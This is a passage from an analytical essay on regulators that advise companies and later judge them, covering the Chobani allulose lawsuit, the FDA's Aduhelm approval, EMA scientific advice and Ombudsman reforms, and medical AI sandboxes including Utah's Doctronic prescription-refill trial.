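A firm that persuades the regulator that advised it not to act may still be sued by people the regulator does not control. Chobani, an American yogurt company, had much better evidence of approval than Coinbase. It sells a "zero sugar" yogurt that contains about four grams per serving of allulose, a sweetener that the body barely metabolises. Under FDA rules, a sugar-free food must contain less than half a gram of sugar, and allulose counts as a sugar because the rules define sugars by their chemistry.

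In 2020 the FDA told manufacturers that it would not take action if they left allulose out of the sugar total on their labels. Chobani needed a temporary permit because its filtered milk did not fit the official definition of yogurt. *Guidance for Thee, But Not for Me* (Andrews 2026) reports that the FDA reviewed the proposed label, demanded changes to the parts about allulose and sugar, and announced its approval in March 2023.

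Morrison Foerster's *Allulose Claims Face Growing Class Action Scrutiny* recounts that shoppers sued Chobani that May for deceiving them. They relied on state consumer laws, which can't add to federal labelling duties but can punish a company for breaking them. A district court dismissed the suit because of the FDA's guidance. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit asked the FDA what its rule meant. The FDA replied that allulose was a sugar and that its 2020 guidance had only described when it would enforce the rule.

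The appeals court agreed and revived the suit in July 2026 (*Franco v. Chobani, LLC*, on FindLaw). It accepted that Chobani could reasonably have felt safe from the FDA. But the permit did not mention state consumer claims, and the court thought a "sophisticated actor" should have known that the FDA's priorities would not protect it from such claims.

Andrews, the general counsel of a pro-business legal group that had also backed the e-cigarette makers, calls this a "bait-and-switch". The complaint has some force. The FDA promised in 2020 to reconsider the rule formally and had not done so six years later, so companies had only the guidance to go on. Andrews also cites *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), in which the Supreme Court refused to follow an agency's new reading of its rules because doing so would have caused "unfair surprise" and large liabilities for past conduct. The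 Seventh Circuit did not discuss that case. But the agency's reading in *Christopher* was new, while in Chobani's case the FDA had said in 2016 that companies must count allulose unless it changed the rule.

Andrews goes too far in writing that the approved label "meant nothing". The judges left Chobani free to argue in the lower court that the approval itself blocks the state claims. Chobani may also persuade a jury that "zero sugar" does not mislead ordinary shoppers, who might care more about how the product affects their blood sugar than about its chemistry.

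This was a private lawsuit rather than enforcement by a public authority, though an attorney general could use similar state laws. The FDA's brief is also surprising, coming from an adviser. To avoid embarrassment, the agency could have defended its guidance and the label it had helped to write, but it gave a reading that helped the people suing the company it had advised. This was easier for the FDA than bringing its own case would have been, since it could say that it was only answering the judges' question.

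### Why officials follow guidance that does not bind them

The law professor Nicholas Parrillo found that officials are often quite rigid about their guidance, though these rulings might lead one to expect agencies to depart from it whenever it suits them. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, published in 2019, he interviewed 135 people from government, industry and campaign groups across eight fields of regulation. Critics had long suspected agencies of using guidance to impose rules without the public consultation that formal rules require. Parrillo found that firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but seldom because officials act in bad faith.

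Much of the rigidity comes from officials' wish to be fair. If they make an exception for one firm, its competitors will want to know why, and so may campaigners, journalists and members of Congress. Officials also fear that one exception will bring many more requests. Following the document is easier than making a well-reasoned exception, which takes staff time to assess, usually needs a senior person's agreement and must be recorded so that others can get the same treatment. Senior officials also have reasons to back their subordinates, so a firm that appeals to them may not succeed.

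Parrillo mainly studied firms that wanted to depart from guidance, but similar habits could protect firms that followed it. Suppose an agency has told an industry that a practice is acceptable, and the practice turns out to be harmful. The agency may be legally free to sue, but its officials would hesitate to punish one firm for doing what they had told the whole industry was acceptable, and most people would think they were right to hesitate. Outsiders could mistake this effort to be consistent for capture or embarrassment.

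The effect is probably weaker for private advice, because competitors and journalists cannot complain that an agency contradicted a conversation they never heard about, and its enforcement staff may not know the conversation took place. The pressures also vary between agencies. Parrillo lists the CFPB's regulation of nonbank firms, such as Upstart and Payactiv, among the areas where firms have weak incentives to follow guidance.

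### A losing argument can still be expensive

The law gives most advised firms little protection, but regulators need time and money to defeat their arguments. The e-cigarette makers lost most of their case three and a half years after the FDA refused Triton's products, and the dispute over the marketing plans was still unresolved. The SEC spent 20 months suing Coinbase without reaching a trial.

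Such cases can also expose an agency's internal arguments, and a company can make officials explain old emails under oath even if its claim of implied approval fails. Fortune (2024) reported that Coinbase's chief legal officer wrote on the day of Failla's ruling that he looked forward to "uncovering more about the SEC's internal views". A second Fortune (2024) article, published days later, explained that Coinbase could now seek documents showing disagreements within the SEC over crypto, or even over Coinbase's share listing.

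This can change a regulator's decision even when the firm's argument is bad. With no embarrassment to fear, the regulator in the toy example acts because its expected benefit of 60 exceeds its cost of 40. Suppose the firm says the regulator approved its product, and this defence would defeat one in twenty of the cases the regulator would otherwise win. The expected benefit falls only from 60 to 57. But if searching records and preparing staff to testify raises the cost from 40 to 60, the cost exceeds the benefit and the regulator does not act.

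A regulator can reduce this problem by writing down what it reviewed, what it told the firm and what it left undecided. For example, staff could record in a one-page note that they had looked at two features of a product and had no view on the rest. The note would answer many claims of implied approval, and it would also protect the firm if the regulator later punished it for one of those two features.

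The SEC and the FDA have large legal departments and were willing to bear the expense of litigation. A smaller regulator facing a rich company might not be. Court records cannot show how often the expense deters regulators from bringing a case, because those cases never produce a judgment.

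## Medicines regulators that advise on a drug and then judge it

The FDA refused nearly all the flavoured e-cigarettes whose makers it had advised, but it had mostly advised them as a group. With medicines, officials may work with a single company for years and then decide whether it can sell its drug. They are judging evidence they helped to shape, so medicines are a good place to look for regulatory capture.

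### How the advice works

A company's main evidence for a new drug usually comes from large "phase 3" trials. These trials take years, and a poor design can waste them. For example, if the company compares its drug with a treatment that doctors have abandoned, the regulator may be unable to judge the drug even if the results are excellent. Regulators therefore answer companies' questions about trial design in advance.

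The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has given scientific advice on about two-thirds of the medicines that companies submit to it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, from July 2019. Companies pay a fee for the advice, as Mezher (2015) explains in *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval*. Two coordinators from an expert working party lead the drafting, and the agency's committee on human medicines adopts the advice, which binds neither the company nor the EMA. When the company later applies to sell the drug, the same committee appoints two "rapporteurs" to lead the assessment of the trial results. The committee then gives an opinion to the European Commission, which makes the final decision.

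In principle, regulators advise on a company's plans and assess the results later. Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues (2025), who write as European regulators, say in *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* that advisers do not assess the data in advance, although early findings inform their recommendations. In the best-known American case, however, officials helped a company analyse trials that had already ended.

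### Two trials with different results

The American company Biogen developed aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 it began two phase 3 trials with the same design. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis found they would probably fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial seemed to show that the drug slowed mental decline and the other did not.

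That May, Biogen's head of research discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. In June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the trials together in a "working group". The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House committees on Oversight and on Energy and Commerce, whose staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents for it.

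The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, including more than 40 working-group meetings. Nobody, including the FDA, knows the true number. For 66 of the calls and exchanges, the staff found no official record beyond emails arranging them. Biogen took the notes at working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which did not file all of them. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) later found only five meetings from that year in the drug's official file (*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

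The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019 their reviewer concluded that the evidence did not meet the legal standard, and around October the agency stopped inviting them.

Biogen applied for approval in July 2020, and in November the FDA consulted a panel of outside experts. The agency and the company normally brief such panels in separate documents. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it to the company's section. The statisticians first saw the document two or three days before their comments were due.

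Even so, ten of the panel's 11 members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. Five members agreed that Biogen had strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques, and six were uncertain.

### A different route to approval

On 7 April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to the drug. Within three weeks the agency had turned to accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases that lack good treatments. A company using this route can rely on a "surrogate endpoint", a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, but can sell the drug in the meantime.

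For aducanumab, the surrogate was the reduction in plaques. Dunn had told the panel in November that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and the agency had written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA did not consult the panel again. The directors of its drug, biologics and cancer centres supported the new plan at a meeting on 26 April, while the head of biostatistics opposed any approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June, and three panel members resigned in protest.

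The approval covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA itself had proposed this broad wording. Some Biogen staff worried that it would damage the company's credibility, but Biogen does not seem to have told the agency about this concern. The FDA explained that the drug should bind to amyloid at any stage of the disease. A month after the approval, following objections from doctors, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the wording.

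Here the officials were more confident than some of the people selling the drug. This is a danger of close contact, because officials who rely on a company for information may not hear about the doubts it keeps to itself. Critics of advice usually worry instead that a firm will win officials over to its own view.

Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for aducanumab, and several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its EU application the same month. In 2024 it stopped selling the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

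### The FDA's defence

The FDA reviewed its own conduct in the spring of 2021, after complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen. The reviewers found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document had been a mistake, because the agency's staff disagreed about the evidence. But they found "no evidence" that the contacts before Biogen's application had been inappropriate. They concluded that working proactively with the company was consistent with FDA policy, given that Alzheimer's patients had no drug that changed the course of the disease and Dunn had thought the successful trial might be "a home run".

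The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees objected that the FDA agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis that might have justified its optimism. This seems a little unfair, since agreeing to study confusing results is different from agreeing to approve the drug. If the drug worked, as the successful trial suggested, patients would have lost out had nobody looked. It is harder to defend the FDA for leaving out the statisticians once they had raised doubts, and then letting the people who had worked with Biogen lead the drafting of the material the panel read.

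The FDA also told the congressional staff that trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, had strengthened the case for using plaques as a surrogate, and that some of those data arrived after the panel met. Later events support the agency's view. A further trial confirmed that lecanemab helps patients, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. It is still unknown whether aducanumab helped anyone, because Biogen ended the trial that might have settled the question.

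After the congressional report, the FDA told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal*, that it often interacts with companies while considering their drugs. In July 2021 the acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had asked the inspector general to investigate the approval, as Advisory Board reported in *Acting FDA Commissioner calls for investigation into controversial Alzheimer's drug approval* (2021). Her request suggests that avoiding embarrassment was not the agency's main concern, though the controversy was by then so public that refusing to investigate might have looked worse.

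### Contact, patients and a loose standard

Close contact with Biogen, desperate patients and a lenient legal standard all pushed towards approval at once. The inspector general's study helps to separate them because it compares aducanumab with 23 other accelerated approvals. The investigators chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed had concerns about them, and drew the other 14 at random. The inspector general found serious concerns about three: aducanumab, the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen, and Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth.

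Eteplirsen shows how strong pressure from patients can be. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that had no good treatment. The FDA's review team thought the drug raised levels of a muscle protein too little to predict any benefit, and an outside panel voted 8 to 6 against it. Most of the six who supported it cited patients' testimony. The director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the team in 2016, citing the lack of alternatives. The director also argued that without approval the company would lack the money to continue its research. The stated reason for this concern was that patients would lose future drugs, though concern for a company's finances can look like capture.

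Neither Congress nor the FDA has defined "reasonably likely" in the legal standard, so one generous decision can lead to others. The FDA later approved three more Duchenne drugs with similar effects on the same protein. A reviewer of one of them doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. The official files record 18 meetings with the maker of eteplirsen, but only three, three and six for the later drugs. So the FDA could be lenient towards a drug without unusually close contact with its maker.

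Close contact also did not always lead to problems. The files record 15 meetings about brigatinib, a cancer drug, and the inspector general had no concerns about its approval. These counts are rough, however. The same table lists eight meetings for aducanumab, a small fraction of the number the congressional staff found.

Within the FDA, the officials who worked most closely with Biogen were among the drug's strongest supporters. This might be because the work won them over or, equally, because the agency stopped inviting the sceptics. The statisticians spent months in the working group without changing their minds, and some of the senior officials who backed accelerated approval headed centres that did not regulate the drug.

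Contact between the FDA and Biogen probably mattered most early on, when it helped Biogen turn two abandoned trials into an application, and again when it shaped what the panel read. The panel still voted no. Directors could approve the drug anyway because a legal route let them do so without proof that patients benefited, and in their memos they cited the need that patients had described to them. An FDA that had worked less closely with Biogen might have reached the same decision in April 2021, if Biogen had applied at all.

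### What European approval rates can tell us

One famous drug cannot show whether advising companies usually makes a regulator more lenient, but European data cover many more drugs. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (2015), a study by the agency's own staff, covers 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. It counts a company as having followed the advice if its trials matched the recommendations on what to measure, what to compare the drug with and which statistical methods to use.

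| Applicants | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sought relevant advice | 106 of 143 | 74% |
| Did not | 62 of 89 | 70% |
| Sought advice and followed it | 74 of 88 | 84% |
| Sought advice and did not follow it | 13 of 30 | 43% |

The researchers could not classify the other 25 companies that sought advice. Approval rates for companies that sought advice and those that did not differed by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Companies that followed the advice had a much higher approval rate. When the EMA defended its system to the Ombudsman, it used the more flattering comparison, saying that 15% of companies that followed its advice failed to win approval, against 25% of all applicants.

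The most innocent explanation is that advice improves trials. Shacat reports in *Scientific Advice Adherence Reduces Approval Time by Months, Analysis Shows* that two-thirds of the plans companies submitted would not have produced the data needed to judge the drug. Of the 79 companies with such plans, 50 changed them as the EMA recommended, and 43 of those won approval, compared with 12 of the 29 that did not change them. The companies that fixed their plans won approval about as often as those whose plans had been sound from the start.

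Leniency could produce the same pattern, because an expert who told a company what to measure may find it hard to say later that the company measured the wrong thing. But companies that sought advice and ignored it did much worse than companies that never asked, which would be surprising if officials favoured every company they knew. Any leniency must therefore have been towards trials that matched the advice, unless officials were also punishing companies for ignoring it.

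More able applicants might also be better at following advice. In the study, companies that followed the advice on trial design received an average of about five "major objections", the serious problems that assessors raise during a review, while those that did not received nearly ten. More than half of that difference came from objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory studies, which a better clinical trial would not fix. Many of the companies that ignored the advice therefore seem to have been struggling with other parts of drug development too.

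An earlier EMA analysis of 148 applications tried to adjust for such differences by comparing companies of similar size whose clinical evidence had received similar ratings. Those that had sought and followed advice still had almost ten times the odds of approval, although the margin of error ran from just over one to 78. If advice worked only by improving the evidence, most of this advantage should have disappeared when the evidence was equally good, so the regulator may also have judged these companies more leniently. But a score from zero to ten is a crude measure of evidence, and the analysts decided afterwards which companies had followed the advice, perhaps knowing which had been approved.

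Selection can also bias the comparison against companies that seek advice. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 78 applicants had sought advice and 18 had not. Most of the drugs in the group without advice belonged to classes that regulators already knew, so their makers may have needed less help and had an easier path to approval.

A better test would compare drugs whose adviser later led the assessment with drugs whose adviser did not. None of these studies does this, and there might be too few cases. The EMA received about 46 applications a year in the 2015 study. The adviser also led the assessment in roughly a tenth of assessments in 2017 and 2018, which would be four or five cases a year if applications continued at the same rate.

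### The Ombudsman's inquiry

That overlap was the main concern of the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU bodies behave. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on her own initiative in 2017. The EMA replied that its committees decide collectively, that its experts declare their interests, and that some fields have so few specialists that barring advisers from assessments could harm public health. Its director, Guido Rasi, wrote that "no single person has the final say on a medicine's approval" (Mezher, 2019, *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*).

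National regulators and drug companies mostly supported the EMA. They argued that using the same experts keeps the assessment consistent with the advice. Many academics and campaign groups replied that experts might feel bound by their earlier advice, or fear for their reputations if they changed their minds.

The European Ombudsman accepted that committees can overrule their rapporteurs, but noted that whoever writes the first draft can strongly influence the debate. She thought it "natural" that someone who had given specific advice might be reluctant to take a different view later. That reluctance is close to the embarrassment that critics of pre-launch advice worry about. In her decision, she did not identify a drug that the EMA had wrongly approved for this reason, and she relied partly on the risk that the public would suspect bias.

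O'Reilly closed the inquiry with five suggestions:

- The EMA should separate advisers from assessors as far as possible.
- When choosing rapporteurs, its committee should consider whether they had coordinated advice on the same drug.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent role in the advice.
- If the EMA had to appoint someone who had been a prominent adviser, it should publish its reasons.
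- It should also publish a log of its contacts with the company before the application, naming the experts.

In November 2019 the EMA agreed to separate the prominent roles "to the greatest extent possible", keep at least one rapporteur free of a prominent advisory role, and publish logs naming the coordinators. By September 2020 it had introduced the separation "where possible", including for COVID-19 medicines, according to EMA's *Reply to the European Ombudsman's letter concerning transparency and independence* (2020).

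Gravanis and colleagues say that separating advisers from assessors is feasible, but warn that it needs careful management and enough staff, in a system that is already short-staffed. They also point out that knowing a drug's history in depth helps an assessor. A new rapporteur may take weeks to learn what the adviser already knows, or miss a weakness the adviser would have spotted. Requiring only one of the two rapporteurs to be new is a sensible compromise, because the other can supply the history.

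The rule might have helped with aducanumab, since Dunn both led the FDA's side of the working group and recommended approval. But it would not have changed the legal standard or the pressure from patients, and the senior officials who supported the decision might have done so anyway. The FDA also had sceptics with some distance from the company, but it gave them too little say.

European officials will probably advise more often. In December 2025, negotiators reached a provisional deal on new EU medicines laws that would expand scientific advice and regulatory sandboxes, according to Mondaq.

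### After approval

Approving a drug is not enforcement, so approval rates are weak evidence of whether regulators that advise companies will also punish them. An agency that approves drugs generously could still be strict if a company later breaks a rule or a drug turns out not to work, and an agency that is strict about approval could be lenient afterwards. Better evidence comes from what happens after a drug goes on sale.

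Makena is the clearest case in which the FDA acted against a drug it had helped toward approval. The agency first told the company that it would not approve the drug without more trials, and the company formally disputed the decision. After three rounds of review and at least 11 meetings, the FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011. The follow-up trial failed in 2019. An outside panel voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and in October 2020 the FDA announced that it intended to withdraw approval. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. A second panel then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

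Long contact with the company did not stop the FDA from withdrawing the drug's approval against the company's wishes. But this was a fairly easy case for an adviser. FDA reviewers had doubted the drug from the beginning and had insisted on the trial that it failed, so withdrawing it proved them right. Aducanumab would have been a harder test, because senior officials had championed it over the objections of their own statisticians. Biogen gave up the drug before the FDA had to decide whether to withdraw it. Medicare, which had no part in the working group, did more than any other authority to restrict the drug's use, but it did so by limiting payment, which was not a sanction.

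Eteplirsen may yet provide such a test. Its follow-up trial was due to finish in 2021, but by January 2025 it had not shown whether the drug works. The delay is weak evidence of favouritism, because late trials are common. In 2022 the inspector general found that more than a third of the accelerated approvals with unfinished trials had trials past their planned completion dates, four of them by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, had spent over $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

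Weak legal powers may explain some of this tolerance. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before approval, and gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs. Congress also created a council of senior officials to keep accelerated approvals consistent. The inspector general recommended that the council advise on disputed applications, such as those where the FDA's reviewers disagree. By May 2026 the FDA had carried out a separate recommendation, on keeping records of meetings, but the inspector general had closed the one about the council as "unimplemented".

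In refusing, the FDA said it feared that directors who had discussed a drug on the council might be unable to hear a company's appeal against the drug's withdrawal. Under the new law, the commissioner can delegate the decision on such an appeal, but not to an official who took part in proposing the withdrawal. The rule, as the agency quotes it, protects a company from having its appeal decided by someone who has already proposed withdrawing its drug. It does not mention officials who advised the company or supported the original approval.

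## Sandboxes for medical software and AI

Health regulators have borrowed the sandbox from finance for medical software, which is harder to judge than a pill because its maker can keep changing it. Britain's medicines regulator gave software firms advice but no permission to sell. The FDA planned to vet firms rather than each of their products. Utah let a company use AI to renew real patients' prescriptions. No participant in these schemes appears to have been sanctioned over the product it brought.

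### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI systems that count as medical devices. The MHRA says applicants had to show that their device was novel, could benefit patients and raised a regulatory problem that was ready for testing. The pilot products included software to help doctors plan cancer treatment and a tool for monitoring how AI performs in hospitals.

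Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the pilot accepted four products from 36 applications and the second phase accepted seven from 51. The two phases ran from April 2024 to spring 2026. Firms worked directly with the regulator on tests that could range from simulations to use in real clinics.

The MHRA separates learning from approval mainly by saying publicly that the Airlock is not approval. It announced that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval" and described the scheme as "not a route to market", according to Medtech Insight's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA's AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer*. It published the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, each with a note that the report was not formal guidance. The MHRA presents the Airlock as a way to find out where medical device rules need changing.

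The British system also partly separates advice from approval. Independent organisations called approved bodies, not the MHRA, certify most higher-risk devices, so the officials who helped a firm in the Airlock do not normally decide whether its product can go on sale. But the MHRA expected the pilot to influence how it works with these bodies. It also polices devices once they are on the market, so it would have to decide what to do if a product it had helped to test in the Airlock later harmed patients.

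Both reports include lessons from an independent evaluation. The evaluators could not have learned much about later enforcement, because the second phase had only just ended when the MHRA announced its report in June 2026. The choice of participants will also complicate any future comparison with other firms. The MHRA picked products that the existing rules did not fit well, and it is harder to prove that a firm broke an unclear rule. Airlock firms might therefore receive fewer sanctions than other firms even if the regulator had never advised them.

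### The FDA's pre-certification pilot

The FDA normally reviews the safety and effectiveness of each medical device. In 2017 it began testing whether it could appraise software companies first instead. A company that showed a good record and good habits could then put some products on the market after a shorter review, or without one. The FDA would check afterwards how the products performed in use, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* explains.

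This could have eased the problem Upstart and the CFPB had with frequent updates. If the FDA trusted how a company tested its updates, it would not need to study every one.

More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple and Fitbit, according to Applied Clinical Trials. In its plan, the FDA promised each company a named contact and a meeting about the products that company intended to develop. The companies would share their internal measures of quality, and the FDA would visit their sites. The contact was close, but the lighter review was an experiment that never became a regular way to reach the market.

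Part of the difficulty was legal. During the pilot, at least one medical technology industry group argued that the FDA needed approval from Congress, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), which concluded that software needed a new "regulatory paradigm" and that creating one would require a change in the law. The results were also thin. In an earlier progress update, the FDA had written that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might show up in data from everyday use. Steve Silverman, who used to run the agency's device compliance work, argued in *Digital Health Precertification* that the pilot had made little impression but that Congress should support another attempt.

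The FDA closed its own scheme and admitted that it lacked the powers to continue. That took some candour, but no company lost its product as a result, and the agency did not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Sanctions against the nine companies would also be weak evidence of how the pilot affected enforcement, since Apple and several of the others sell many products unrelated to it.

If the pre-certification plan had gone ahead, enforcement would have had larger consequences for both companies and the FDA. Suppose a company sells 20 medical apps and one of them fails badly. Under ordinary rules, the FDA can act against that app alone. Under pre-certification, the failure would also cast doubt on the FDA's judgement of the company, and withdrawing the certificate would affect all 20 apps. The threat of losing the certificate might make companies careful, but officials might also hesitate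 to withdraw it.

### What Utah promised Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to study AI, protect the public and encourage innovation. The office can temporarily adjust how state rules apply to one company's AI product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Its first such agreements were with ElizaChat, which offers schools a mental health app for teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

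Its best-known agreement is with Doctronic, an AI health service. For $4, Utah residents can ask Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for any of about 190 medicines. The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the old label and pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for 30 to 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

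The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final version despite its title, and the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing, which polices unlicensed medical practice, agreed not to act against Doctronic for letting AI renew prescriptions, as long as the company followed the agreement's terms. The promise did not bind other state bodies or limit an injured patient's right to sue. It lasted 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Doctronic's trial was still running in November 2026, so the state presumably extended the promise.

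The state kept more freedom than the CFPB had with Upstart, because the state can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. But the agreed response if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations is mild, as the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can use its normal powers. A breach that Doctronic fixed would therefore not appear in a list of sanctions.

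Doctronic also cannot mention the agreement in its advertising without written permission, and the agreement says that the state does not endorse its AI. But the state announced the launch as a "groundbreaking partnership", and in the Department of Commerce's news release, the department's head, Margaret Busse, praised the AI office for giving companies like Doctronic "certainty". Some of the implied approval therefore came from the government, as it did with the FCA's case officers.

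### The medical board asks the state to stop

Under the agreement, doctors would review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review the decisions afterwards. They would then check a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

The trial went live in January 2026. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately. They wrote that they had heard about the agreement only after patients could use the system. They also argued that a refill is a medical decision, because without a fresh assessment a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

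The state refused the next day. The heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out in their *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, so the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They also invited the board to examine the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

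The argument about doctors' review was a good reason not to stop that month, but it was a weaker answer to the board's main worry, which was what would happen once the AI was working alone. The two officials who refused, Zach Boyd and Mark Steinagel, had also signed the agreement with Doctronic for the state. The European Ombudsman worried about much the same overlap between advisers and assessors at the EMA.

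Other groups backed the board. Public Citizen (2026) supported the suspension, and the American College of Physicians objected to any plan for the AI to approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect said "you don't have a say in it", as Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

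### Stricter terms instead of a suspension

Fifteen days after refusing, the AI office proposed in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) to tighten the trial. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients taking certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The office proposed similar checks for some steroids and a blood pressure drug.

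Clinicians had reviewed the list for the state before the launch and had removed several risky medicines, but not flecainide. Embarrassment therefore did not stop the office from publicly correcting a list it had already approved. By July, the state had removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service. The company told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for claims over the AI's renewals. It was right to object because the state and Doctronic had agreed that injured patients would keep their legal rights. But the terms were public, and the office could have objected before any patient accepted them. The office now asks applicants for their customer agreements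 before it signs, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Critics had also wanted the AI to renew a prescription only if it could see the patient's full medical record. The office rejected this and proposed instead that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or having a free call with a doctor, and ask patients who declined both to give a reason. It noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so the rule might exclude people who most needed the service. It added that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record, although it admitted that they may have other information, such as findings from a physical examination.

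It also argued, less convincingly, that the list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for several medicines still on the list.

Finally, the office judged that the data from the trial would probably be worth the remaining risk to patients. Wanting that data is a motive for continuing that has little to do with embarrassment or capture. An office set up to learn about AI learns less when it stops a trial early, and future patients might also lose out if the AI turns out to work well. The motive is respectable, but it gives the office a stake in the decision that a medical board doesn't have.

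By August the office had begun an independent review and set up a joint working group with the board, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The board had not obtained the suspension it wanted, but its public objections seem to have changed the trial.

### What the trial's results show about safety

After about three months, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and noted that the system had firm blocks on dispensing controlled drugs. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited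 patients.

Doctronic later published results for the first five months. The AI recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. At least one doctor supported the AI in 97% of cases, and the company has quoted this higher figure in public.

Doctronic calculated the 97% in a way that favors the AI. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91 and questioned nine. A second doctor then accepted about six of the nine. As described, only those nine got a second review, so it could only raise the score. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The 91% is probably the better guide, though a doctor who asks for more information has not necessarily found a dangerous mistake.

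The doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then apply to an older version of the AI.

The trial is also small. According to records obtained by journalists and described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Doctronic says it has seen no adverse events. By a standard rule of thumb, even if nothing goes wrong in 600 cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 200. Doctors were also approving the AI's renewals for at least the first seven months, so these cases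 are even weaker evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. And if a patient stays on the wrong medicine and becomes ill a year later, perhaps nobody will connect the illness with a refill.

### From one trial to a permanent gate

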